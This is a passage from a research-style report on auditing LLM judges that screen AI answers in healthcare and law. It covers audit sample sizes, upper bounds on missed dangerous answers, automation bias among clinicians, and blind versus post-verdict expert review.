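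Suppose experts audit 100 randomly chosen passed answers and find no dangerous errors. The earlier formula for a judge that catches every dangerous answer, with 1 − x in place of the sensitivity, gives the highest plausible share x of dangerous answers:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

Up to about 3% of the passed answers could therefore be dangerous, or 295 out of 10,000. This upper limit is calculated for a sample with no errors, using the same method that Badshah and colleagues use for their thresholds. One dangerous answer among the 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

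| Random passed answers audited, with no dangerous error | Highest share of dangerous answers still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A small audit will usually miss rare dangerous answers. If 0.2% of the answers the judge passes are dangerous, an audit of 100 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. But a hospital that checks 100 answers a week will have checked 3,000 after 30 weeks, and it can pool the results as long as the system, the judge and the mix of questions stay the same.

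The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every dangerous error, which is optimistic. In the study of AI-drafted messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. If an auditor catches a third of dangerous errors and finds none in 100 answers, up to about 9% of answers could still contain one. If the auditor catches only a quarter, the limit is about 12%. Having two experts read each answer independently may lower these limits more than auditing a few extra answers would.

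### Does the judge's verdict sway the expert?

An expert who sees that a model judge has called an answer safe may read it less carefully. No published experiment appears to have shown clinicians or lawyers an automated judge's verdict on a text and measured how it changed their own. The closest evidence comes from clinicians who received a machine's advice about a patient.

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

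| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The gap between results after correct and wrong suggestions includes the benefit of the correct ones, so it overstates the harm of the wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 healthcare professionals, did compare wrong advice with a baseline and found that it significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy.

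Advice from language models seems to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians relied too heavily on a leading language model even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent text makes the problem worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. There is anecdotal evidence from the Polish examination, where some committee members at first found the models' failed judgments convincing.

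Showing experts the reasons for a judge's verdict may not help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. The lawyers in the LegalBenchmarks.ai workflow had some protection because they saw the reasoning of two judges that disagreed. They would have had no such warning if they had seen only one judge's confident argument.

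Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary care, compared notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison pooled all the notes, so it doesn't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

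One clinical trial has tested signals that resemble a judge's verdict. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to groups that worked through six invented cases. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Decentrialz, the intervention combined information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The aim was to make physicians more critical of a model's diagnosis. A test of escalation would also need wrong signals, such as a green light on a dangerous answer.

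### Blind review or review after the verdict

The influence of a judge's verdicts on experts matters most when the experts are measuring the judge's accuracy. Suppose 100 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 70 and passes 30. Experts who review the answers without seeing the verdicts and find all 100 will correctly put the judge's sensitivity at 70%. If seeing the label "safe" leads them to overlook 15 of the 30 answers the judge missed, they will count only 85 dangerous answers and overestimate the sensitivity at 82%.

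Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a system similar to a judge. They used gpt-oss 120B, a large model, to flag medication problems in the records of 277 patients. One clinician, who could see what the system had flagged, then graded the results. According to this grading, the system recognised every patient who had a problem. That may be true, but the result would have been the same if the clinician had trusted the system whenever it found no problem.

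The researchers looked for signs of this risk by running the system ten times on each patient. If a clinician confirms the system's first verdicts more often than the system repeats them, the clinician may be following the system. This is a cheap check for a hospital without a second expert, but it can't replace a blind review.

Experts should not rely on the explanation that comes with a flag. In the same study, the system identified all the problems and proposed a correct solution for only 47% of patients, so the explanation can describe the wrong problem even when the record was correctly flagged.

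Reviewing an answer after seeing the model's verdict has advantages. If the model flags a missing fact, the clinician knows where to look, while a blind reviewer has to search the whole text. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI gave either a first or a second opinion on a diagnosis. On average, both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but a safety check depends on what happens when the AI is wrong.

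Calibration samples and audits should therefore be blind, as the physicians' reviews were in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. A hospital can mix passed and escalated answers in a single queue and hide the judge's verdicts. In urgent everyday cases, showing the flag immediately may be worthwhile because it saves time. When there is time for a full reading, the expert can record a verdict before seeing the judge's verdict and reasons, then decide whether to revise their own. If the hospital keeps both of the expert's verdicts, it can count how often experts corrected a mistake after seeing the judge's verdict and reasons, and how often they abandoned a correct decision.
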